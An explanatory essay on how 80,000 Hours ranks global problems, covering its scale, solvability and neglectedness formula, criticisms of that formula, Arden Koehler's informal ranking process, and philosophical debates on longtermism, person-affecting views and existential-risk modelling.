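# Arden Koehler on how 80,000 Hours ranks world problems

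## What 80,000 Hours compares when it ranks problems

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average working life, is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it as part of effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for the most effective ways to help others. It publishes career advice, a podcast, a job board and a list of what it considers the world's most pressing problems, with the dangers of advanced AI at the top. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the staff explain that they rank problems by where additional work and money would do the most good, judged impartially and given how the rest of society already spends its resources, rather than by how bad the problems are. A terrible problem with a large and well-funded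 workforce can therefore rank below a smaller one that almost nobody works on.

Arden Koehler was a philosophy doctoral student at New York University, studying metaethics (roughly, what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true), when a friend suggested that she go to an effective altruism conference. Someone there argued that eating chickens is worse than eating cows, because more chickens die per calorie. She had never heard anyone put numbers on a moral choice like that. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* has entries under her name from 2019 to May 2026. In 2023 she said she made the final decision on the order of the problem list, and in a 2025 comment she wrote that she ran the organisation's web programme. In late November 2026, its staff page, *Meet the team*, did not include her.

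80,000 Hours compares problems by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, cutting its probability by one percentage point counts as saving about 80 million lives, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, even though the work would make no difference ninety-nine times in a hundred. Extinction is the clearest example of an *existential risk*, a risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It makes existential risks look far worse than they otherwise would, because such a catastrophe would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. *Near-term causes*, such as global health and factory farming, are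 problems people prioritise mainly for the sake of beings alive now or soon. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### The formula and a worked example

What 80,000 Hours wants to know is how much good one more dollar, or one more person, would do. Nobody can estimate that directly for a problem like pandemics, so the organisation splits it into three ratios:

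- **Scale** = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Solvability** (or tractability) = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels out the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

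80,000 Hours first scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefines it as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. That share is 10% to 100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. The organisation says Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, particularly helped with the design. It has also converted the ratios into scores on a logarithmic scale, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* explains that a difference of two points on this scale means a factor of ten.

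On its problem list, 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, about 1/500th of what climate change receives. At the lower figure, pandemic prevention gets $1 billion and climate change gets $500 billion. An extra $10 million would then increase the pandemic budget by 1% and the climate budget by 0.002%, which makes pandemic prevention 500 times more neglected.

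For the money to do 500 times as much good, the other two ratios must be the same for both problems. Solving a tenth of either problem must be worth the same, and a given percentage increase in resources must solve the same share of each. The second condition looks odd at first, because a 1 per cent increase is $5 billion for climate change and only $10 million for pandemics, yet each would have to solve the same share of its problem.

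Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. In the simplest version, returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of total spending solves about the same share of the problem, whether spending goes from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $500 billion to $1 trillion. If a doubling solves 10% of either problem, the extra $10 million solves about 0.14% of the pandemic problem and 0.0003% of the climate problem, and the ratio is still close to 500. If a dollar instead always solved the same share of either problem, however much others had already spent, doubling the climate budget would achieve 500 times as much as doubling the pandemic budget. Climate change would then be 500 times more solvable, which would cancel out its disadvantage in neglectedness.

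The 500 depends on which spending one counts. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours puts government and grant funding at roughly $100 billion for climate change and, as an upper estimate, $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics, a tenfold gap. Philanthropy alone gives $6–10 billion to climate change and $1 billion to pandemics. A note to the same chapter puts all spending on disease outbreaks at around $130 billion in 2024, most of which wouldn't help against a novel engineered pathogen, and concludes that pandemics are at least five times more neglected. Other choices widen the gap, since climate finance of every kind comes to about $1.6 trillion and the pandemic work that looks most effective probably gets under $100 million. The organisation also believes the two problems differ in scale. It thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, whereas in its reading of the scientific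 consensus, climate change will do enormous damage without ending civilisation. Its case for prioritising pandemics would therefore hold even if the funding gap were much smaller, provided one accepts its view of scale.

### How large the differences might be

80,000 Hours claims that, all else equal, additional work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable in expectation than work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. Familiar causes tend to affect people in only one or a few countries, and other people have already taken the best opportunities.

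The lower figure, 100 times, comes from multiplying two estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, the world's poorest people have about a twentieth of the income of people on the US poverty line. The value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to income, so it should go about 20 times as far for them. Choosing the best health programmes rather than typical ones gives perhaps another factor of five. As a cross-check, government agencies in rich countries will pay over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell has found charities that save a child's life for about $3,000. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because it sets a typical programme in a rich country against one of the best in a poor one. 80,000 Hours concedes in a note that comparing the best programmes in each would give a figure more like 20 times.

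The estimates for AI risk are less precise. The same chapter suggests that work on AI risk is "plausibly" 100 times better than the best global health work. That would make it 10,000 times better than typical domestic work and ten times the top of the range on the problem list. EA Concepts reports that in 2016 the organisation's scores put AI risk more than 1,000 times above health in developing countries. These are rough estimates, and the gap between AI risk and global health has changed by about a factor of ten.

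Todd made a more general case for large differences in a podcast conversation with Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He was chief executive at the time but was not speaking for the organisation. He argued that anyone who cares about the common good makes a mistake by not searching for the best ways to serve it. His argument has three premises. *Spread* means that actions differ greatly in how much good they do. *Identifiability* means that people can find the unusually good ones with moderate effort. *Novelty* means that what they find differs from what they would have done anyway. Koehler observed that the argument fails if any one premise is false. Todd agreed, but thought a realistic sceptic would be a bit unenthusiastic about all three.

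He argued mostly by example. He estimated that a graduate who gives away $8,000 a year might save the equivalent of 200 lives over a career, at $1,500 each. An editor's note says GiveWell's estimate for actually saving a life was then about $3,400, which more than halves the total. One convincing example like this supports all three premises, because the opportunity is large, somebody found it, and most people do not take it.

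Koehler asked what a sceptic could say, and she and Todd each suggested some answers. One was that if most sensible people disagree with you about what matters most, you should defer to them rather than trust your own analysis. Todd replied that a strong form of this argument would mean nobody could ever discover a new priority. He also raised regression to the mean: when a rough calculation shows some problem to be 100 times better than everything else, the most likely explanation includes an error in that problem's favour. He had no complete answer to this, but said a modest correction still leaves large differences. The correction should be biggest for speculative estimates, and he accepted that it might lead back to something like global health.

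Koehler raised objections to favoring neglected problems. People may be worse at working on a neglected problem because they have no experience with it, and they may struggle to get grants or be heard. Todd accepted much of this. He said an extra dollar goes further in a neglected field, but a person can often command more dollars in an established one, so there may be a "sweet spot" between obscure and obvious problems. Koehler was not persuaded that the most obscure problems are worse choices. She suggested that the first person to write about climate change might have mattered a great deal even if nobody listened for 30 years.

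She also asked whether there might be an efficient market for doing good, in which others have already taken every outstanding opportunity. Todd replied that gaps remain because markets serve those who can pay, governments serve their own citizens and focus on the next election, and future generations have no say in either. But he granted that just a few donors focused on effectiveness could use up the best options, and that something like this had happened with childhood vaccination, where the Gates Foundation and governments had taken the easy opportunities. Koehler responded that one can then move to another field. That works as long as the other fields still have outstanding opportunities, which funding data alone cannot show.

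### Criticisms of the formula

Because the terms in the formula cancel, one could put any quantity in the middle and still end up with good done per dollar. The split is therefore useful only if its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. It breaks down for a problem that nobody works on, because any spending is an infinite proportional increase and solvability is undefined. Neglectedness also depends as much on what other people have already given as on one's own gift. Giving $10 million to a $1 billion field increases its funding by 1%, while giving $20 million to a $10 billion field increases it by 0.2%.

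One reply to the algebraic objection is that solvability, as defined here, is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing per percentage change in another, and economists often use elasticities. The product is correct if each part is estimated at the current level of spending. A percentage change is undefined when spending starts at zero, but very few problems receive nothing.

The reply does not address the empirical worry that diminishing returns vary from field to field and that people who use the formula may simply assume them. Developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease yields most of its value at the last step. A young field may need years of groundwork before anyone can see which opportunities are good. A crowded field may still have excellent opportunities if the people in it choose badly. Anyone who dismisses climate change just because it is "not neglected" has skipped the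 question of how fast returns fall there. The right person in a crowded field may also achieve far more than a poor match in an empty one. 80,000 Hours accepts this, and says that an opportunity with better personal fit may multiply someone's impact by 100. It leaves fit out of the ranking for each reader to weigh, although a factor of that size is enough to cancel the lower end of its claim about how much problems differ.

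*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay from May 2022, makes a different criticism. It accepts logarithmic returns but argues that they imply a narrower range of solvability than 80,000 Hours uses. The organisation's scales span eight orders of magnitude for scale, six for neglectedness and four for solvability. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress, and most problems that are solvable at all should do better than that. A problem ten times more solvable would be solved by a single doubling, which is rare. Solvability should therefore vary by a factor of about 100 across most problems, rather than the 10,000 that the scale allows. This makes it a much stronger claim than it sounds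 to guess that a cause 300 times larger than another may also be 100 times less solvable.

If *u*(*R*) is the good that *R* dollars have done and *U* is the good of solving the whole problem, then solvability is *u*′(*R*) × *R* ÷ *U*. If returns are logarithmic, *u*′(*R*) is some constant *k* divided by *R*, so *R* cancels and solvability is *k* ÷ *U*, regardless of how much has already been spent on the problem.

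The essay allows for exceptions. Clearing a pile of rubbish has linear returns, and teleportation may be physically impossible, or at least there is no clear way to work on it. One reader called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a starting guess for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. The reader gave the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where people did know the structure, since going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a great deal. Another reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. That example complicates the ranking because it suggests that very neglected problems are sometimes neglected for the same reason that they are hard to solve.

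For most problems, the narrower range for solvability still seems the better default, and it makes the ranking depend more on scale. Solvability can then move a problem up or down by at most a factor of 100, while scale varies over eight orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours says that scale in particular depends on a person's values and worldview.

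## How the list is made, and how much rests on judgement

Someone has to estimate the inputs to the formula and then rank the problems. On 20 December 2023, Vasco Grilo asked who did this and how in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the movement debate its priorities. Grilo, who had discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, wanted to know whether the ranking combined particular people's ratings and, if so, whose ratings they were and how much weight each person's carried. He suspected that the answer affected many careers. In a 2022 survey of the movement, 58% of about 3,480 respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

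### How Koehler settled the order

Arden Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisors on their personal rankings, and the staff also kept discussing the order among themselves. She treated the existing list as a *prior*, a starting view to adjust as evidence comes in. That list reflected the organisation's past research and the opinions of Benjamin Todd, Howie Lempel and Robert Wiblin, among others. As "point person" for the list, she then decided how to combine all this, without a formula or a vote. She expected her own views to have an outsized influence as a result, though she said she put a lot of emphasis on other people's views and wanted a list that the organisation could stand behind.

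The formal role of point person was new that year. 80,000 Hours admits in *Our mistakes* that its web team had put off deciding what counted as a house view, even as the staff grew and disagreed more. It gave the web director the job of resolving this in 2023. Naming one person at least made clear who was responsible for the ranking.

Treating the old list as a prior is reasonable, since years of research went into it, but doing so can count the same opinion twice. Most advisors have presumably read the list, and if it has shaped their rankings, their survey answers partly repeat the prior. The prior also matters more now than it did in 2023, because 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI and expects its views on them to go out of date.

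Koehler said the article about each problem should give the reasons for its position on the list. But she said that she and her colleagues more often changed the order first, in response to surveys, feedback or events, and only sometimes revised the article afterwards. A reader who wants to know why a problem has moved may therefore find only the older argument.

### The abandoned scores

80,000 Hours used to publish numerical ratings of causes. Its early list, *Which cause is most effective?*, rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness. Research on which causes to prioritise tied for first with promoting effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours warned that it might be biased because it worked on both. Even then, the causes were not ranked strictly by their total ratings. Research policy, with a total of 9.5, ranked above factory farming and global health, which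 had 10 each. These totals may not mean much, though, because 80,000 Hours said the ratings did not correspond to any scale.

The logarithmic scores that followed did correspond to estimated quantities. In a profile of AI risk from about 2017, Wiblin gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, based on a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century; 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on $10 million of annual funding; and 4 out of 8 for solvability, based on a guess that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. On this scoring system, the 2016 gap of more than a thousandfold between AI risk and health in poor countries is over six points. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* calls the problem highly tractable but puts current spending at about $300 billion a year, which makes it far less neglected than AI risk.

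80,000 Hours did not take these gaps literally. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call, although three points is a factor of about 30. *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (2022) quotes another warning from 80,000 Hours, that some scores "could easily be wrong by a couple of points" and might be too spread out. The essay concludes that factory farming could easily be level with AI. AI's lead over global health is more secure. If AI's total were two points too high and global health's two points too low, a thousandfold gap would shrink to tenfold.

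Koehler said the organisation dropped the numbers because the rough calculations behind them did not drive the staff's views, and because the results looked more precise than they were. The first reason is more serious, because if the scores did not produce the ranking, studying them would not have shown readers how it was made. But she added that scale, neglectedness and solvability still substantially drove the organisation's views. The staff seem to have used the framework to decide which questions to ask, then answered them by judgement.

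Dropping the scores also made it harder to see how far apart the problems are, because a ranked list gives only their order and verbal ratings can hide very large differences. A forum user called OmariZi could not see why AI ranked so far above factory farming when the summaries on the site looked so similar. 80,000 Hours called the potential impact of work on AI "very large" and of work on factory farming "large", and described both problems as moderately tractable. Someone named Ben, writing as one of the organisation's staff, replied that the order was partly "an overall judgement call" and gave the figures behind it. 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at about 10%, and thought that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%. Dividing the first figure by the second makes AI 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale. The two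 problems were roughly equal in other respects, so nearly the whole difference came from one guess about how much factory farming matters to the long-run future. A reader who disagrees with that guess can work out how much the ranking would change from the figures, but not from the words "large" and "very large".

### Objections to the process

Grilo suggested that Koehler combine the survey answers with a formal rule, as forecasters normally do, and check whether the result differed from her own. He conceded that he knew of no research comparing formal and informal methods for combining only a few forecasts. She did not respond to this suggestion, which was probably his best one. She already had people's individual rankings, so finding each problem's median position would have taken little extra work. She could still have made the final decision herself, and the medians would have shown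 how far she had moved the list from her respondents' views. Outsiders cannot work this out because 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. Her worry about false precision also applies less here, since a median of rankings is no more precise than the list she was already publishing.

He also asked whether she had considered building a new weighted model from whatever did drive the staff's views. The old scores had amounted to one, with equal weight on the logarithms of the three factors. Koehler was unsure, because the organisation had only two research staff, other improvements might matter more, and she guessed that a new model would still give a misleading sense of precision. Neither of them mentioned that with unequal weights the total would no longer measure good done per dollar, or that someone would still have to choose the weights by judgement.

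Grilo's most ambitious idea was to replace the single ranking with several. One would rank problems by how much working on them improves welfare over the next few decades. Others would rank them by the effect of that work on economic growth, the risk of global catastrophe, the risk of extinction this century, or the spread of positive values. He expected farmed animals to come first on the welfare list and AI to come first on the extinction list. At the time, climate change was fifth among the top problems, and factory farming and global health were not in that group. Grilo thought factory farming and global health were each more likely than climate change to come first on one of his lists.

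Separate rankings might have helped a university teacher in the same thread, who was wary of recommending 80,000 Hours to students who were not longtermists. Koehler told the teacher that the organisation was not trying to be partisan and wanted to work out what was most pressing, all things considered. She did not reply to the proposal for several lists. Such lists would let readers apply their own values but would not settle which list to follow, which is the question 80,000 Hours most wants to answer. The organisation has since adopted the order Grilo preferred for climate change, and by March 2026 listed it below both factory farming and global health.

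Another commenter asked how 80,000 Hours weighs an advisor's values against their expertise. Koehler called this a hard problem and said she had no formal approach. Ideally an advisor would have both. She cared about credentials and not much about values for an article on becoming a great software engineer, but values mattered a lot more for one on balancing doing good with doing what you love. She did not say how much each matters for ranking world problems. The ranking seems to need both, because estimating the chance of a pandemic takes expertise, while comparing the pandemic with the suffering of chickens depends heavily on values.

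Grilo pointed out that all six advisors named on the website had close links to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler answered that there were many others, but some did not want to be listed and some had only answered a few quick questions. Her answer does not show that these others were any more varied. She said the organisation usually struggled to get more specialists because it did not know enough credible ones with time to spare, not because their values were wrong. But she also said that people who share its values tend to be more excited to work with it. This means the advisors will lean towards its existing views even if nobody chooses them for that reason.

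80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* explains why the organisation does not simply defer to specialists on which problems matter most. People usually become experts in a field because they already think it important, so as a group they tend to overrate it. 80,000 Hours therefore filters their opinions through its own judgement and also asks accomplished generalists. But the same argument applies to the generalists it surveys, whom it describes as sharing its values. Many of its advisors care about future generations and existential risk, and presumably did before anyone asked them to rank problems. 80,000 Hours also often draws on research by Coefficient Giving, its biggest funder. It concedes that all this could be a source of bias and that, if its worldview were deeply mistaken, it would probably struggle to find out. Surveying people who reject that worldview would be an easy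 partial check, even if Koehler or her successor gave the answers little weight.

### Choosing a problem from the list

Even an accurate ranking would not tell a particular person what to work on, because it compares problems on the assumption that the reader could contribute about equally well to each, which is rarely true. Koehler made a similar point about careers in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research* (2019), where she advised people frustrated by their job search to use the site to find their own best career rather than "the" best careers. In another forum comment, she accepted that 80,000 Hours might not emphasise personal fit enough, and that it was reasonable to think the organisation led at least some people to give up too much of it.

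The organisation's ranking of career paths does take some account of what readers can do. Koehler told Grilo that it marks down paths that hardly anyone can follow, and gave becoming US president as an extreme example. When a commenter objected that even a 0.01% chance of the presidency might be worth pursuing, she agreed that it might, but still thought the site should give its space to goals that a healthy handful of readers could reach. A path can therefore rank low because few people can follow it, even if it would be excellent for those few.

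By 2020 many readers had taken the organisation's priorities too literally. In its account of its mistakes, 80,000 Hours describes an informal poll from early that year, which found that engaged members of the effective altruism community thought it valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-run future, two to five times more highly than its staff did. The organisation responded partly by publishing broader lists. On 22 June 2020, Koehler posted *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours’ current priorities*, which describes 30 other problems. She and her colleagues compiled it from their own ideas and suggestions from six advisors, and if a problem came up twice, they took that as a reason to include it.

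The post starts from personal fit, noting that people's talents, experience and temperaments differ. It then argues that diminishing returns give a community more reason to spread out as it grows.

This is easy to calculate if returns are logarithmic. Suppose one problem is ten times as promising as another when equal numbers of people work on them, and nobody outside the community works on either. The value of one more person is then proportional to 10 divided by the number already on the first problem, and to 1 divided by the number on the second. A community of 110 people does best with 100 on the first and 10 on the second. If 105 people work on the first and only five on the second, the next person does about twice as much good by joining the five, even though the first problem would still rank higher on a list that compares the two with equal numbers of people on each.

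Exploring a new problem also helps other people. If someone investigates surveillance policy, others can use the findings to decide whether to follow, and the larger the community, the more people benefit. Many of 80,000 Hours' advisors guessed that 5–20% of the community's resources should ideally go to issues it had not historically worked on, and the post estimates that the real share was well below that. But fit matters here too. Koehler warned that a new area has less training and infrastructure, and that people who enter it may eventually have to create their own jobs. She thought it would suit self-motivated, creative people with relevant experience or a strong interest in the problem.

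Several of the 2020 candidates have since moved up. Koehler's 2020 post suggests that 80,000 Hours should perhaps have focused much more on war between great powers, since existing peacebuilding is not always aimed at preventing the worst conflicts. By March 2026, the organisation had added great power war to its main list, below AI and pandemics, and space governance to its emerging challenges, a category for more speculative problems. Although settling space seemed far off in 2020, Koehler argued for working on its governance early because treaties are hard to renegotiate once they exist, and countries may find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who would gain from them.

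The 2020 post also includes the risk of stable totalitarianism, in which better surveillance or much longer lives might let a regime last almost indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) replaced that entry with AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of the list. Wild animal welfare rose too. In 2020, 80,000 Hours grouped it with issues it thought somewhat less useful for improving the long-run future, and by 2026 it ranked just below factory farming and above global health. 80,000 Hours made both the original suggestions and the later promotions, so the promotions are only weak evidence that exploring these issues was worthwhile. They do show how much the order can change in six years, a small part of the career a reader might be using the list to plan.

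## How much weight the far future gets under uncertainty

In a 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, voters marked how far they agreed that what people ought to do depends above all on effects in the far future. The claim comes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism, and is stronger than calling the long-run future a key moral priority. Koehler marked 70% agreement, according to *All of Arden Koehler's Comments + Replies*. The slider is hard to set precisely, and in another such poll she wrote that she was aiming for about 80% and seemed to be missing it.

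Koehler called it "insanely hard" to know what will affect the far future, and how, but thought people should try anyway, often by using heuristics. One heuristic she liked was to ask which actions put humanity on a good trajectory, for instance toward doing well in 100 years. She thought that having reason to expect an action to improve the long-run future broadly was an extremely strong and usually overriding reason to prefer it to an action that looks worse for the long run.

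How much weight the far future gets depends largely on how often anyone has such a reason. A sceptic could accept everything Koehler wrote and still hold that nobody ever has one. The 100-year heuristic helps a little, because people can say something about what would leave a society in good shape in 2125 and almost nothing about the year 12,000. But many of the actions it favours would also appeal to someone who cared only about the next few decades. The harder cases are actions that make the near future worse for an uncertain gain much later. In the other poll, Koehler wrote that she wasn't sure she was doing good now, because the effects of her work were so uncertain that they might be negative.

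She has also argued that facts about AI bear on whether longtermism is correct. As she understands it, longtermism requires that people can affect the long-term future in expectation. Some think the only workable way to do that is to reduce the risk of extinction in the coming decades or century, because all other effects are too complicated to predict. If that risk is high, and especially if it comes mainly from one source in the near future, it is plausibly easier to reduce. So evidence that AI could soon kill everyone would be evidence that people can affect the long-term future.

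### If creating happy people doesn't count

One way to resist longtermism is to deny that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. According to *person-affecting views*, morality is about improving people's lives, not creating more people who would be happy. Many people feel that parents have a strong reason not to have a child who would be miserable, but no duty to have one who would be happy. If failing to create happy people wrongs no one, preventing extinction would still save everyone alive at the time, but it would lose most of its value because the trillions of people who might have lived later would add nothing.

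In January 2021 Koehler posted *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations"*, written to save her colleagues time. Greaves had called the view in Christopher Meacham's 2012 paper the best theory she had seen in the person-affecting spirit.

Meacham holds that people should choose the outcome with the least total harm. An outcome harms a person if she exists in it and would have been better off in another available outcome. If she doesn't exist in the other outcome, her welfare there counts as zero. A child with a welfare of −5 therefore suffers five units of harm by being born, while a child with a welfare of +5 suffers none. Never being born doesn't harm the happy child either, because an outcome can only harm people who exist in it.

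So far this gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a woman can have a child now with a welfare of 3, or wait and have a different child with a welfare of 8. Neither child would be better off if she chose differently, so neither choice does harm, yet most people think she should wait. Meacham solves this by treating the two possible children as *counterparts*, who count as the same person when outcomes are compared. Having the first child then does five units of harm. His rules pair people across outcomes one to one, match those who already exist with themselves, and make as many pairs as possible. If several pairings are still possible, he uses one that minimises the harm in the outcome being assessed.

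Koehler found Meacham's theory interesting and coherent, and she accepted one of its drawbacks. Philosophers often assume that adding a third option shouldn't change which of two others is better, and Meacham rejects this assumption. Doing so lets him avoid a paradox. Adding people with decent but lower welfare to a happy population seems no worse than leaving it alone. Raising the average and making everyone's welfare equal then seems better, yet the result seems no better than the original population, so the judgements conflict. When all three options are available in Meacham's example, adding people without equalising welfare does 40 units of harm, adding them and equalising does 10, and keeping the original population does none, so his theory favours the original. Koehler thought it plausible that a choice could be wrong simply because a better one was available.

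Koehler was less persuaded by how Meacham's theory works. Assigning zero welfare to people who don't exist and the rule about minimising harm both seemed ad hoc to her, and she saw little reason why people should have moral claims based on counterparts with whom they have nothing in common. Her main objection was about extinction. In an example with invented numbers, 7 billion people are alive and 11 trillion more will be born, of whom 10 trillion will have good lives and 1 trillion will have lives slightly worse than nothing. Bombing the planet to extinction would deprive 6 billion people of 20 units of welfare each and another billion of 9 units each, a total harm of 129 billion units. Letting history continue would do a trillion units of harm, and the good lives would offset none of it, however good they were. Meacham's theory therefore favours the bombing, which seemed to Koehler "so,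 so wrong".

Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed the summary, noticed a problem that arises even if every future life is good. Suppose a couple can have no children, two children with a welfare of 2 each, or two with welfares of 3 and 1. In either family, one child is a unit worse off than a counterpart in the other family, with 2 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 2. Having no children is the only option that harms no one. Since the future can nearly always be arranged more equally or less equally, creating happy people would almost never be permissible. Koehler thought Meacham's best defence was to deny that real choices ever have more than two options, but this would undermine his answer to the paradox.

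Some readers objected to her method. One agreed with her that adding happy people makes the world better, but said it makes more sense to judge theories by their underlying rationales, since philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all our intuitions about populations. Another suspected that she simply rejected the central person-affecting idea and that the bombing example added nothing. Koehler replied that some intuitions matter more than others, and that we may be surest about a theory's conclusions. She also admitted that she was unsure how else to proceed, which was part of why she had left philosophy.

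The summary left her less confident that person-affecting views can be made to work, and a modest drop in confidence seems fair. The bombing example counts against theories on which future misery matters but future happiness can't compensate for it. Someone could instead ignore future people altogether or give them less weight, though those positions have their own difficulties. Meacham's theory is also only one of the person-affecting views.

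### If the danger never goes away

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that even someone who counts every future person equally may overestimate the value of preventing extinction. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk lowers it to 18%, which makes humanity two percentage points more likely to survive. Survival brings the value of this century and a chance at later ones, which together are worth five centuries in expectation if the risk is 20% in each. The reduction is therefore worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were only 2% per century, removing a tenth of it would add just 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the reduction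 would still be worth a tenth of a century.

If *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk, surviving this century is worth *v* ÷ *r*. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*, whatever the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. Koehler's argument from AI was about how large a fraction people could remove. In this model, a larger fraction increases the gain, but only up to that limit.

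The result changes if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, survival is worth about 1,000 centuries, and 2% of that is 20 centuries. The 20 follows from his formula, and the other figures below are his own.

| Risk per century | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in centuries |
|---|---|
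| 20% forever | 0.1 |
| 20% for one century, then 0.1% | 20 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 16 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 2.8 |
| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 1.6 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 160 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly enough. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but he points out that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, more seriously. He replies that technology, rather than consumption, drives the risks from AI and engineered pathogens, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

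He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, because the subject is too large for the paper. This is probably the most important case for 80,000 Hours. The version he mentions is Nick Bostrom's, in which a single entity takes control of civilisation and manages its risks. That argument would be awkward for 80,000 Hours, which also ranks extreme concentration of power among its top problems.

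The assumption that every century is equally valuable also matters. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a version of Thorstad's argument on the forum, one reader suggested that a later century could be worth a billion times as much as this one, based on how much of the sun's energy humanity might use. If later centuries were worth even a thousand times as much, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain the value of about 80 present centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20% per century forever. Thorstad agreed that constant value was unrealistic. He had modelled steady growth, and if value grows linearly, the gain at 20% risk is only half the value of the present century. But he hadn't modelled a rapid rise to a high plateau, and he invited the reader to do so.

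Another reader thought a temporary danger was less surprising than Thorstad suggested. The reader argued that humanity has survived for a long time, so the risk must have been low in the past, and anyone who accepts that it has jumped to 20% has already accepted the most surprising part. Someone replied that the risk could also keep rising with technology, or rise and fall repeatedly. The reader admitted overlooking the possibility of repeated rises and falls, but still thought nobody could confidently rule out a short time of perils before looking at the evidence.

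Arden Koehler and her colleagues had discussed Thorstad's arguments after hearing him on a podcast. In the 2023 thread about how the list is made, she said the arguments showed that reducing existential risk was probably not of "astronomical" value, though it could still be very valuable. She accepted that reducing existential risk isn't a complete proxy for being a top priority and that other considerations can't be ignored.

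The university teacher who had raised the matter thought Thorstad's criticism went further, and that more plausible assumptions, especially about background risk, seriously weakened at least some existing cost-effectiveness estimates. The teacher was more doubtful about individual projects than about changes that keep risk low for a long time. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, so a project that makes one century safer leaves most of the danger in place. The teacher did not deny that reducing risk was worthwhile, but thought its dominance over other causes rested on implausible assumptions.

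Koehler's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown that existential risk doesn't matter, but it doesn't settle the ranking, because "very valuable" could put AI ten or a thousand times above global health. When comparing AI with factory farming, though, the staff member called Ben expressed the stakes of both problems as shares of the future's value. A less valuable future would therefore reduce the stakes of both, and any benefit to animals alive now would count for relatively more.

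### Acting now or saving for later

Longtermists who agree about all this can still disagree about what to do. In September 2020 Koehler interviewed Benjamin Todd about the options in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, where he again spoke only for himself. He distinguished four positions by when the most influential moments will come and whether people can identify them in advance:

- **Patient longtermists** think now is no more influential than later, or that people will understand the risks better in future. They favour building a movement, research into priorities, and saving money.
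- **Broad urgent longtermists** think the next few decades matter unusually much but aren't sure which dangers will prove decisive. They might work to prevent war between great powers, since war makes it harder to cooperate against any threat.
- **Targeted urgent longtermists focused on existential risk** think they know the main dangers. In 2020, 80,000 Hours concentrated on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and extreme climate change.
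- **Targeted urgent longtermists focused on other lasting changes** might also work on AI, but because its design could fix certain values in place for a very long time, even without a catastrophe.

Todd leaned towards the existential risk view, with patient longtermism second. He thought everyone should want some mixture, and that perhaps 10% of resources could reasonably go to broad work, which was then getting less than a couple of per cent. Koehler didn't choose among the four, but she pressed him on how they fit together. She asked why people shouldn't just wait if they can't identify the influential moments. She then suggested that people might recognise such moments when they arrive, as long as somebody is watching for them. Todd thought that sounded more like patient longtermism.

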